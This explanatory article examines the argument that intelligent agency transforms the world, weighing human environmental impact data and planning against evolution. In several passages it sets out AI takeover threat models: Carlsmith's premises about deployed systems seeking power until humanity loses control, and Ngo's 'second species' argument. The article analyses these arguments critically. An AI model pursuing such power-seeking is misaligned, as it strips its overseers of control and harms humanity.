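# Intelligent agency as a force that transforms the world: the argument from human impact

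## What is the claim that intelligent agency is a powerful force?

Intelligent agency is the pursuit of goals by beings that can plan, learn, reason and communicate, whether they act alone or in groups. Humans are the best-known example. Some philosophers and computer scientists who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) count intelligent agency among the most powerful forces that have acted on the Earth. Their evidence is mainly what humans have done. This one species of primate has built cities and particle colliders and wiped out other species, and the survival of its closest relatives now depends largely on its decisions. These researchers warn that if people make agents much more intelligent than themselves, they should expect large effects that may be hard to control.

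The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that intelligent agency is "an extremely powerful force for controlling and transforming the world," and that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire. He presents this view as the "backdrop" to a longer argument, and adds that the warning would apply in much the same way to a new biological species.

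He starts from three human works: the city of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider (the particle accelerator near Geneva) and the Bingham Canyon Mine (an open-pit copper mine in Utah). They illustrate what he calls an unprecedented scale and sophistication of intentional control over the environment. The collider is the clearest example, because engineers designed it to a specification and got roughly what they specified. Tokyo is the result of a very large number of separate plans, and nobody planned the whole city in advance. The people who dug the mine wanted copper, and the enormous hole was a by-product.

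### The terms

Those differences are why transformation should be distinguished from control. Transformation is any large change to the environment, intended or not. Control means changing the environment towards a chosen outcome and keeping it there despite disturbances. Evidence that humans have altered the planet is therefore not enough to show that they control it. For example, humans have warmed the climate but do not control it.

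Carlsmith uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities: planning, learning, communicating, reasoning, remembering, imagining, experimenting and cooperating. Although intelligence has many dimensions, he thinks we can still say that one being has more of it than another, just as we can say that a mansion is a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. He does not use the word to mean a general capacity for achieving objectives. Under that definition, it would be true by definition that intelligent beings tend to get what they want, and human history could not be evidence for or against the claim.

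Agency means pursuing objectives using a model of the world. Intelligent agency combines agency with intelligence, in an individual or a group. The combination matters because either can be present with little of the other. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, as an agent because it plans its moves, but it models only the board.

Power is whatever helps many different agents reach many different objectives in a given environment. Money is an example, since it is as useful to someone founding a hospital as to someone opening a casino. What counts as power depends on the environment, since the same money would be worthless to a castaway.

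### Where agency begins

Carlsmith's model case of agency is planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The traveller has a picture of how actions lead to outcomes, compares those outcomes with what she wants, and chooses her actions accordingly. If the airline cancels her flight, she can use the same picture to find another way. Someone who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down is exercising the same kind of agency.

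On Carlsmith's account, a rolling ball, a forest fire and a thermostat don't count as agents because none of them does anything close enough to planning with a model of the world. A ball rolling downhill dependably reaches the bottom, but nothing in the ball represents the bottom. A forest fire is harder to exclude because it tends towards the same sort of result from many starting points. Katja Grace, a researcher at the organisation AI Impacts, often uses it as an example of something that meets many proposed definitions of agency without being an agent. A thermostat comes closer still, because it responds to the room and corrects deviations. But a simple thermostat only applies one rule to one reading to hold a temperature somebody else chose, and it has no model from which it could work out that an open window is causing the problem. Carlsmith stresses planning because the word "trying"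 is too easy to stretch. For example, people will readily say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but would rarely say that it is planning to.

"Close enough" is a deliberately loose standard. A system meets it if an observer can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner, whatever its internal mechanism. Much human behaviour doesn't meet the standard, such as the reflex of pulling a hand off a hot stove, and it is often unclear how much modelling and planning goes into animal behaviour. Carlsmith grants that the whole area is muddy and lists this among the most likely ways for arguments of this type to mislead.

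### The argument in steps

Carlsmith makes his case in continuous prose. Broken up, it runs as follows.

1. Humans control their environment on a scale, and with a sophistication, that no other species has matched.
2. Human cognitive abilities, working through inherited culture and technology, are central to that control.
3. Those abilities are nowhere near a hard limit.
4. Other agents could have more of them, and people will probably be able to create such agents at some point.
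5. It is therefore reasonable to expect dramatic effects from such agents, and reasonable to wonder how well people could control the results.

Supporting the first step of the argument requires measuring how much land, rock and living matter humans have altered and comparing that with what other organisms have altered. Because the step is about control, it also requires some evidence that the results matched what people intended.

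The claim that cognition explains the human position is harder to test because only one species has ever held that position. Useful evidence would come from comparing animals of differing intelligence in the same habitat, people with and without the knowledge their society hands down, and more and less able individuals and groups. Carlsmith suspects that a single human, unaided and uneducated, would fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, and he accepts that one can dispute how much of the credit belongs to intelligence rather than accumulated culture.

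Some of the evidence that intelligence could exceed the human level is physical. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, while a machine has neither restriction. But faster or larger hardware is not the same as better thinking, so it also matters whether anything outperforms the best humans at actual tasks, and by how much. Carlsmith cites machine successes in calculation, game-playing and image recognition, as well as the variation in ability among humans and across species. These examples show that greater ability is possible in some areas, but not that it is possible in all of them or how far it could go.

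The conclusion depends on two more conditions. The effects will be dramatic only if additional cognitive ability keeps producing gains and does not run into obstacles that thinking cannot remove. Control will be difficult only if the makers of new agents cannot shape them well enough. Carlsmith is more confident about the impacts than about the difficulty of control, since he says it is reasonable to *expect* the impacts and only to *wonder* about control. The five steps do not give a probability that people would lose control.

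### What other writers add

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of this claim in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*. Five million years ago, he writes, the ruling predators had teeth, claws and strong muscles, and their prey had shells, horns and venom. A brain lying in the street would not look dangerous compared with these. This contrast shows only that an organ's appearance is a poor guide to what it can do.

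In *Superintelligence* (2014), as the Oxford Martin School summarises it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes humans' dominant position to capabilities of the brain that other animals lack, and he observes that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (transcribed by Amara), he called technology the proximate cause of modern productivity and a change in the brain the ultimate cause. He compared Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. Only about 250,000 generations separate the two from their last common ancestor, and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve, so he argued that the differences between their brains cannot be very complicated. He concluded that relatively minor changes led from broken-off branches to intercontinental missiles,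 and that further changes to "the substrate of thinking" could have enormous consequences too.

The number of generations limits how much new machinery evolution could have added, but it does not show that this machinery was sufficient by itself. A small change may have mattered only because it made something else possible, such as the accumulation of knowledge over generations. If so, the lineage crossed a threshold in the change from ape to human, and another change of the same size might not have an equally large effect.

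Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, attribute the human advantage to versatility. In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they note that a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale descends for miles, but humans have gone faster and deeper in metal vehicles they designed. No human ancestor was selected for deep-sea travel. Humans learned how to do it, so Yudkowsky and Soares propose judging a mind's generality by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. They compare a newcomer who memorises the route to each shop with another who studies a map of the town. The map takes longer to use, but it also works for journeys nobody has made before. They admit that no mature theory of generality exists and that they cannot define it formally.

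Unlike Carlsmith, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, from the same supplement, defines intelligence as whatever does a certain kind of work, much as an engine is anything that turns other energy into motion. That work consists of prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about a chosen outcome. Because there is only one reality to predict, two minds that start from the same information tend to agree in their predictions as they improve. They may still steer toward different outcomes, as two equally skilled generals do on opposite sides of a war. Knowing that an agent is highly capable therefore tells an observer very little about what it will do with that capability, a point the five steps leave out.

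In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critic objects that this definition assumes its conclusion. If intelligence includes steering the world, then every sufficiently intelligent system shapes the world by definition, yet the critic notes that an economist can understand markets without directing them. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by arguing that very good prediction itself requires steering, since a physicist who wants better predictions must design experiments, obtain stronger magnets and change plans midway. That makes a pure predictor harder to build, but it does not show that any system that predicts well will also try to rearrange its surroundings. Carlsmith avoids the objection by treating intelligence and agency separately and asking what happens when one being has both.

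The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the comparison with apes the "gorilla problem". AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes the definition from his book *Human Compatible* (2019): whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines with substantially greater intelligence. The problem arises even if the machines intend no harm. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), an article based on the book, Russell answers the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who had argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, yet humans dominate them anyway. This shows that an agent can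 dominate without leading on every dimension, but it leaves open which dimensions matter. Superiority at arithmetic is not enough, since, as AI Impacts remarks, a pocket calculator surpasses every human at sums without dominating anyone.

In 2020, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the argument its other common name, the "second species" argument. In his version, AI systems eventually surpass people at the kinds of task people rely on to maintain control, and humanity becomes only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo adds motive to the argument, writing in the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles* that human success required a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as intelligence. His argument has four premises: that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will pursue large-scale, long-term goals of their own,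 that those goals will conflict with what people want, and that the systems will gain control of humanity's future as a result. He is most confident of the premise about intelligence and least confident of the one about autonomous goals, and he concedes that his reasoning about goals may lean too heavily on the human example. Capable minds without a drive to survive and thrive would be intelligent without being agents in the full sense, and human history provides little evidence about what they would do.

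### How far the comparison with other species goes

Carlsmith calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight," because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths. A forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, objects that humans and chimpanzees are a sample of one. It notes that chimpanzees share their range with leopards, do not reshape it to their own purposes, and fairly often die when they meet leopards. The writer, who claims no expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the most intelligent animal in a region controls it.

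These cases count against the simple rule that the more intelligent species dominates. They fit better with a threshold, marking a qualitative difference, that humans crossed and other animals did not. The argument then depends on whether there is another threshold above the human level, which the animal evidence cannot settle. Carlsmith also observes that human control over other species has limits. In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith still calls the comparison the most succinct argument for AI risk and values it as an aid to intuition, but repeats that the logic is very far from airtight.

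Carlsmith's main reservation is that people who build new agents have more control than chimpanzees had over the arrival of humans. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolutionary process that produced humans, and had no say in what humans would want, how many there would be or when they would appear. People who build new agents can influence all of that, and they can also test an agent before relying on it, or decline to build it. Bostrom counts getting to make the first move as humanity's one advantage. The reservation follows from the general claim, because people who deliberately shape what they make are themselves exercising intelligent agency, and if that force is as potent as Carlsmith believes, the builders can use it first.

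Carlsmith says it is a substantial further question whether people will use their chance to steer well enough. He finds the parallels between evolution and present methods of training AI systems "somewhat sobering". Bostrom is fairly optimistic that people could build a system that learns what they value and acts on it, but he expects the technical problems to be difficult and warns that someone may work out how to make such a system powerful before anyone has worked out how to make it safe. The chance to steer considerably weakens the analogy with the chimpanzees, but it does not guarantee a good outcome.

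Carlsmith still thinks some worry is warranted, because humans have shown what intelligent agents can do to an environment, and more intelligent agency could plausibly do more. This argument does not depend on ranking species.

### The general claim and the argument for catastrophe

In his report, Carlsmith then makes a separate argument with six premises: (1) by 2070, people will be able to build capable, strategically aware planning systems; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than superficially attractive systems that do; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in damaging ways; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He put the probability that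 all six are true at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and at more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

The general claim is much weaker than that. It includes no date and no assumptions about commercial incentives or what the new agents would want. Someone could accept that intelligent agency is the most powerful force in the planet's recent history and still think catastrophe very unlikely, for instance because builders will choose systems that do not plan, or will manage to give acceptable objectives to those that do. The case for catastrophe depends more closely on the general claim. If human power owed little to planning and reasoning, or if further gains in those abilities changed little in practice, there would be much less reason to think that an agent with the wrong objectives could take control from the people trying to stop it.

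## How much have humans changed the Earth compared with other life?

Researchers have tested the measurable part of Carlsmith's first step, the scale of human control, by estimating the mass of living things and of concrete, mapping farmland and counting extinct species. They found that humans have made very large changes in a short time. The geological record shows that microbes and plants made larger changes over much longer periods.

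### The weight of humans and other mammals

By weight, humans are a tiny part of life on Earth. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes and bacteria about 70 billion. Humans hold 0.06 billion, roughly one part in ten thousand of the total and about as much as termites or a single species of Antarctic krill.

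Humans and their livestock now far outweigh all wild mammals. People contain about 60 million tonnes of carbon, livestock about 100 million, and wild mammals, from mice to whales, about 7 million. Before the wave of large-mammal extinctions that began some 50,000 years ago, mammals contained about 40 million tonnes, nearly all of it in wild animals. The carbon in wild mammals has since fallen about sixfold, while the total for all mammals has risen about fourfold.

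Nobody can count all these organisms, so Bar-On and colleagues combined hundreds of partial studies. For plants, they compared national forest surveys with satellite measurements and put the likely error at a factor of 1.2. For microbes in the sea, they multiplied the average number of cells at each depth by the volume of water there and by the carbon in a typical cell. They think their total for bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten, and their total for animals by a factor of five.

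Bar-On and colleagues describe their figures for the world before humans as a crude first step. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that many people who repeat those figures ignore the uncertainty in them. If the ancient herds were larger than they assumed, the total mass of mammals has grown less than fourfold, but the mass of wild mammals has fallen more than sixfold.

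Even the number of wild mammals alive today is disputed. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Moran, Antman and colleagues, 2023) collected population estimates for several hundred species, used a model to estimate the rest, and put the total live weight on land at about 20 million tonnes. *Total population reports are ill-suited for global biomass estimation of wild animals* (Santini, 2024) objected that more than 97 per cent of the population estimates came from the Red List of threatened species, which follows inconsistent standards, and that the total was probably far too low. *Reply to Santini et al* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) answered that scaling up from local population densities, as the critics proposed, gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species and implies implausibly large populations. Humans weigh about 430 million tonnes in total, so they would still outweigh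 wild land mammals even if the original estimate were several times too low.

A newer series, described in the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), shows that the total mass of wild mammals on land and at sea has fallen from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million, while that of humans and domesticated animals has reached about 1,100 million. Marine mammals account for most of the loss, having fallen from 130 million tonnes to 40 million, mainly because of industrial hunting. They have recovered only partly in the forty years since the ban on commercial hunting of great whales. The researchers reconstructed the series from historical databases and population records, and Nature Asia describes the decline more cautiously as "more than half".

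Weight alone is a poor measure of what animals do, so *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each group's mass by the distance it travels in a year. The human total is about 4 trillion tonne-kilometres, some 40 times the total for wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods. The figure for wild land animals could be wrong by a factor of three, which isn't enough to change the ranking. The total for marine animals is still far higher, at about 30 trillion tonne-kilometres, although fishing and whaling have reduced it from about 80 trillion in 1850.

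### Buildings, farmland and harvests

Humans weigh little compared with the things they make. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) estimated the total weight of all solid objects that people have made and still use. They added up national and global records of materials since 1900 and subtracted what had been demolished or scrapped. The total was about 1.1 trillion tonnes, mostly concrete, gravel and sand. They calculated that it overtook the dry weight of all living things in 2020, give or take six years.

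That date depends on what one counts. If one includes the water in living things, the date moves to about 2037, with an uncertainty of ten years. If discarded objects count as well as those in use, it moves back to about 2013 on a dry-weight basis. Elhacham and colleagues left out rock that miners dig up but do not use, so their total omits much of the material removed from a pit like Bingham Canyon.

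The growth in the mass of human-made objects is clearer than the date when it overtook the mass of living things. Human-made objects weighed about 3 per cent as much as living things in 1900, and their mass has since doubled roughly every 20 years. People now add about 30 billion tonnes a year, which is more than the average person's body weight per person every week. Nearly all of this growth came long after human brains had reached their present size, which is relevant to whether individual brains or accumulated culture caused it.

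People also use most of the land. Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, combined satellite maps with national farming and forestry statistics. For 2020 they assigned 15.7 million square kilometres to crops, 47.1 million to grazing, 19.9 million to forestry and 1.6 million to buildings and roads. These uses cover 64 per cent of the land they mapped, which includes some snow-covered ground. They cite a share of more than two thirds for ice-free land alone. Much of that use is light, since grazing land ranges from fertilised pasture to remote scrub. The satellite product behind the maps classifies land correctly only a little over 70 per cent of the time.

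A measure called human appropriation of net primary production takes account of how heavily people use the land. Net primary production is the new plant matter that grows in a year, after subtracting what the plants burn to stay alive. Matej and colleagues estimated how much would grow if nobody used the land, and then subtracted what remains for other species after people have converted land and harvested it:

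*appropriation = potential growth − growth left in ecosystems*

For 2020 that gives 62.3 − 50.6 = 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon, or 19 per cent of potential growth. Harvests account for 10.3 billion tonnes and land conversion for the other 1.4 billion. The share is 68 per cent on cropland and 15 per cent on grazing land. With irrigation and fertiliser, the world's cropland as a whole produces more plant growth than its natural vegetation would have, so farmers take a large share of a total they have increased.

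The weakest part of this calculation is the potential growth, because nobody can observe what would grow on a field if people had never farmed it. Different vegetation models give estimates of about 60 to 78 billion tonnes for the year 2000. *Human appropriation of net primary production estimates in the Xinjiang grasslands* cites earlier, higher global results of 25 to 30 per cent, which would still leave at least 70 per cent of potential plant growth on land unappropriated by humans.

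### Extinctions

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) records 989 species as extinct since 1500, about 0.6 per cent of those assessed. *Circling the drain* reports that slightly fewer than 700 vertebrate species have disappeared altogether or from the wild, and that many more losses have probably gone unrecorded, especially among small invertebrates.

These totals are small, but the rate is high. *Q&A: Extinctions and the impact of Homo sapiens* reports that about one bird or mammal species a year was recorded as lost over the past century, and that a species normally lasts 1 to 10 million years. There are about 16,900 species of birds and mammals. At one loss a year, the average species would last about 17,000 years, so birds and mammals are disappearing roughly 60 to 600 times faster than normal. It is much less certain whether insects and plants are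 disappearing at a similar pace.

Biologists disagree about whether a mass extinction is under way. Ceballos and Ehrlich studied land vertebrates and concluded that genera (groups of closely related species) were vanishing at a rapidly accelerating rate that threatened civilisation. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, looked at all plants and animals and found that 102 genera had been lost since 1500, or 0.45 per cent of those the IUCN had assessed. Three quarters of the lost genera had lived only on islands, and losses were highest in the 1870s, the 1890s and the first decade of the twentieth century.

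Assessors have examined only 3 per cent of the genera of arthropods, the group that includes insects, so many extinctions could be missing from the record. Wiens and Saban reply that better-studied classes of animals do not show consistently higher losses, and that few genera of fish and amphibians have gone extinct, though most have been assessed. Their evidence counts against the claim that losses of genera are accelerating, but it is compatible with species going extinct far faster than normal. Mass extinctions in the fossil record removed roughly three quarters of species, a far larger share than humans have removed so far.

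### What microbes, plants and animals did without planning

Cyanobacteria are microbes that live by photosynthesis and release oxygen as waste. Until about 2.4 billion years ago, the air held less than a thousandth of one per cent of the oxygen it holds today. Geologists know this from a pattern of sulphur isotopes in old rocks that forms only when oxygen is almost absent. Oxygen became a permanent part of the atmosphere over roughly the next 200 million years, in the Great Oxidation Event. Geologists are uncertain how high it rose at first, but it took well over a billion more years to approach modern levels. The oxygen rusted iron on land, produced new kinds of minerals and eventually allowed large animals to breathe.

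Plants began to spread over the land about 470 million years ago and had formed forests by about 385 million years ago. Their roots broke up rock and held soil in place, and buried plant matter took carbon dioxide out of the air. Bar-On and colleagues think land plants held about 900 billion tonnes of carbon before human civilisation, about twice as much as they do now.

Animals alter soil and water too. In 1881 Charles Darwin estimated that earthworms in many parts of England bring more than ten tons of earth per acre to the surface each year, or about 25 tonnes per hectare. The 30 billion tonnes of material that people add each year would come to about 2.3 tonnes per hectare if spread evenly over the world's land. But worms keep turning over the same soil, whereas buildings and roads accumulate. Beavers dam streams and flood valleys, and the longest known beaver dam, in northern Alberta,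 stretches more than 750 metres.

The table compares these changes with three caused by humans. The rates for oxygen and land plants are rough averages, found by dividing the size of each change by the time it took. The rate for plants assumes that the first forests held as much carbon as forests did before farming began.

| Change | Size | Duration | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photosynthesis fills the air with oxygen | About 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen today | About 2.4 billion years | About 500,000 tonnes a year |
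| Plants cover the land | Up to about 900 billion tonnes of carbon | About 85 million years to the first forests | About 10,000 tonnes of carbon a year |
| Earthworms turn over soil | Local, with no reliable global total | Continuous | About 25 tonnes per hectare a year in English fields (gross) |
| Beavers dam streams | Local ponds and wetlands | Years to decades for a typical pond | Days to weeks for one dam |
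| Humans make solid objects | About 1,100 billion tonnes | Mostly since 1900 | About 30 billion tonnes a year now |
| Humans reduce plant cover | About 450 billion tonnes of carbon | About 10,000 years | About 45 million tonnes of carbon a year |
| Humans add carbon dioxide to the air | About 1,100 billion tonnes | Since about 1850 | About 20 billion tonnes a year now |

### Which version of the claim survives?

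Microbes have made a larger change to the planet than people have. The oxygen that photosynthesis put in the air weighs about a thousand times as much as the carbon dioxide that humans have added, and human life depends on that oxygen. Cyanobacteria are a vast group that has existed for billions of years, while humans are a single young species. That difference matters when comparing species, but it doesn't support the claim that intelligent agency is the most powerful force, because the rival force is photosynthesis rather than any particular microbe.

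Human impact stands out much more for its speed. The mass of carbon dioxide in the air is now growing about 40,000 times faster than the mass of oxygen grew on average over two billion years. That average hides any bursts, however, and rocks that old cannot show what happened within a single century. Microbes can also be very active while oxygen accumulates slowly. Photosynthesis in the sea, most of it by microbes, produces roughly as much organic matter each year as photosynthesis on land, and about five times what humans appropriate, but other organisms consume nearly all of it. People removed half the world's plant matter much faster than plants first built it up, partly because destruction is easier than growth. No other single species is known to have changed so much of the planet within a few centuries, although the asteroid that struck 66 million years ago did its damage faster.

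The case for humans is stronger on variety, because no other species changes the world in nearly as many ways. Cyanobacteria changed it through one chemical process, whose consequences then spread through the air, oceans and rocks. Beavers cut wood and build dams. People do everything in the last three rows of the table, and they also make plastics, breed animals, carry species across oceans and redirect rivers. Planning lets them choose a new method for each new aim.

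Almost by definition, humans have deliberately changed the Earth more than any other life has, since a microbe, for example, has no plans. Carlsmith's argument depends on how much of the change humans caused was intended, and on whether people can maintain a result once they achieve it.

### Intended changes and side effects

People meant to produce the buildings, crops and cattle, even if nobody planned the worldwide totals. Most of the plant growth that humans appropriate is also deliberate harvest, although that figure includes some waste.

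Nobody burned coal or oil in order to warm the planet. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that it was about 1.1°C warmer in 2011 to 2020 than in the late nineteenth century. The decline of whales involved both intended and unintended effects, because whalers meant to kill each whale but did not want to run out of them. Similarly, farmers who clear forest want the field but not the carbon dioxide that clearing releases.

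Most extinctions are also side effects. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* lists species that people introduced to new places as a cause of 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions, more often than it lists hunting, harvesting or farming. Islands lost the most species because their animals had little experience of mammalian predators. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* counts 236 extinctions since 1500 among land vertebrates that lived only on islands, and 72 among all other land vertebrates.

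Human activity can lead to the loss of bird species through a long chain of causes. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* reports that in Hawaii, foraging pigs changed the habitat in ways that helped introduced mosquitoes spread, and the mosquitoes carried malaria and pox to native birds. The study reports no known case of a natural catastrophe wiping out a full bird species since 1500. Human responsibility for the losses is therefore well established, but the losses are evidence that humans transformed the environment without controlling the results.

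People have since begun to correct some of this damage. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* reviews more than a century of attempts to remove invasive vertebrates, mostly rodents in recent decades, from islands. It covers 1,550 attempts on 998 islands and reports that 88 per cent succeeded. Eradication can halt or reverse the decline of native species, but it cannot bring back those already lost.

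### The ozone layer

The clearest case of humans deliberately correcting their effect on the whole planet involves the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light and exists only because photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because these chemicals are stable and safe to handle. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that this stability would let CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone.

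In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone at ground level thinning from 3 millimetres to 2. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It at first only halved production of the main CFCs, but later amendments required rich countries to end production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010.

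By 2022, countries had eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol, according to an assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. In 2016, Susan Solomon and colleagues reported that the September ozone hole had shrunk by about 4 million square kilometres since 2000, and they attributed more than half of this to falling chlorine levels. According to the 2022 assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The hole still varies a lot from year to year with the weather, smoke and volcanic eruptions.

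Control includes recovering from disturbances, and the agreement has done that too. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements from South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back. Some of the replacements for CFCs also turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce those too.

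Conditions for phasing out CFCs were unusually favourable. A small number of companies made them, substitutes were available, and the ozone layer could begin to recover once people stopped releasing them. Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to cut because fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, yet annual emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 to about 37 billion in 2024.

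## How does planning change the world in ways that evolution and instinct do not?

Molina and Rowland worked out the danger of CFCs before anyone had seen the damage. Planning uses that kind of reasoning about causes to choose actions, which lets an agent respond to events that have not happened yet. Natural selection cannot do this, and instinct can do it only where past selection has prepared an animal for the event.

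### The steps of a plan

Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on how the Yanomamö people of the Amazon hunt armadillos. An armadillo lives several feet underground, in a burrow that may run for many yards and have several entrances. The hunters begin with a goal, an armadillo to eat, and a model of cause and effect. They know that a certain cloud of insects over a hole means the burrow is occupied, and that smoke will fill the burrow and leak out of every other entrance. This model lets them compare methods before trying any. Digging up the whole burrow would take far too long, and a fire at one entrance alone would let the animal escape through another. So they light a slow, smoky fire at one entrance, seal the others with earth, and listen with their ears to the ground before they dig.

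Hunters observe the result of a plan and revise it. On one armadillo hunt, they dug several holes and missed each time. One man knotted the end of a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. He then pulled the vine out and laid it on the ground to show the line of the tunnel. They dug where they had heard the knot and found the armadillo on the first attempt. Hunters had learned some of these techniques from earlier generations and improvised others on the spot.

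An agent that compares methods in advance loses only the time it takes to think a bad one through. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this lets our hypotheses die in our stead.

Natural selection also produces solutions, but it does so by keeping what has already worked. Organisms vary, and the genes of those that leave more offspring become more common. This process has no representation of a future state, so it cannot favour a change for its later usefulness if the change has no use now. For example, the nerve that controls a giraffe's larynx runs from the brain down the whole neck, loops round an artery near the heart and climbs back up, a detour of several metres. The route was short in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors, which had no necks, and evolution has only lengthened it since. An engineer could see that a direct route would be better and draw one.

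### Ten steps with five options each

A model can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose a result takes ten steps, with five options at each step, and only one sequence works. There are 5^10 = 9,765,625 sequences. A blind searcher learns from each failure only that one sequence does not work, so it may have to try them all, and on average it will try about half. An agent whose model can check each step separately needs at most 5 × 10 = 50 checks.

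Planning shortens the search only when the agent can check parts of the problem separately. With ten steps and five options for each, an agent that can only check steps in pairs has five pairs with 25 combinations each, or 125 checks. If it can only check them in two blocks of five, it needs 2 × 3,125 = 6,250 checks. If it can judge nothing until all ten steps are in place, it does no better than a blind searcher. The agent's model also has to be accurate. An agent that picks the right option nine times out of ten will get all ten steps right only about 35 per cent of the time, so planners need to watch what happens and correct their mistakes.

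Natural selection does much better than blind search when partial success brings some benefit. If each correct step helps a little by itself, a search that starts with all ten steps wrong, changes one at random in each trial, and keeps the changes that help will find the right sequence after about 117 trials on average. Large populations can also run many trials at once. Ten billion bacteria fit in a few spoonfuls of broth and could carry about a thousand copies of each of the 9.8 million possible sequences.

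Planning therefore has its greatest advantage over selection when early steps bring no benefit until later ones are in place, or when each trial is slow. If each trial took a human generation of 25 years, 117 successive trials would take nearly 3,000 years, while a person might get through 50 checks in an afternoon.

### The cognitive niche

In 1987 the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore argued that this difference in speed explains much of what is unusual about humans. They called the human way of life the "cognitive niche". Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that benefits from keeping it. Over many generations, prey evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences. Humans can invent a trap, or learn to soak the poison out of a root, within one lifetime. In Pinker's version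 of the theory, other species can respond to these new attacks only over evolutionary time.

Language and cooperation add to what people can do with causal reasoning. Language lets people share what they have worked out, including things their listeners have never seen. Pinker cites an estimate that a typical English speaker can produce or understand at least 10^20 different sentences, which is the number of possible 20-word sentences if there are ten choices for each word. Cooperation lets unrelated people do what one person could not, such as spreading out across a landscape to drive game. These abilities reinforce one another, since know-how is a good thing to trade. A hunter can teach someone else to build a trap and still build one himself.

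Pinker supports the theory with data on hunter-gatherers. Men in these societies eat more calories than they produce until they are 18, and their output peaks at 32 and stays high until 45. He takes this as evidence that hunting depends on knowledge that takes many years to acquire. He admits that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to establish why human ancestors entered this niche and other animals did not, because there is only one such species to study.

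Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, doubted that it could have produced a mind capable of mathematics and philosophy, because foragers had no use for them. Pinker replies that people use metaphor to apply abilities that evolved for physical and social problems to abstract subjects. The details are speculative, but people plainly do reuse old abilities in some way, since they now reason about viruses, which no forager ever saw.

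The human advantage is smaller against organisms that evolve quickly. A large mammal takes years to reproduce, while a mosquito takes weeks and some bacteria take less than an hour. Mosquitoes evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT while health workers were still trying to eradicate malaria with it.

### Planning in apes and corvids

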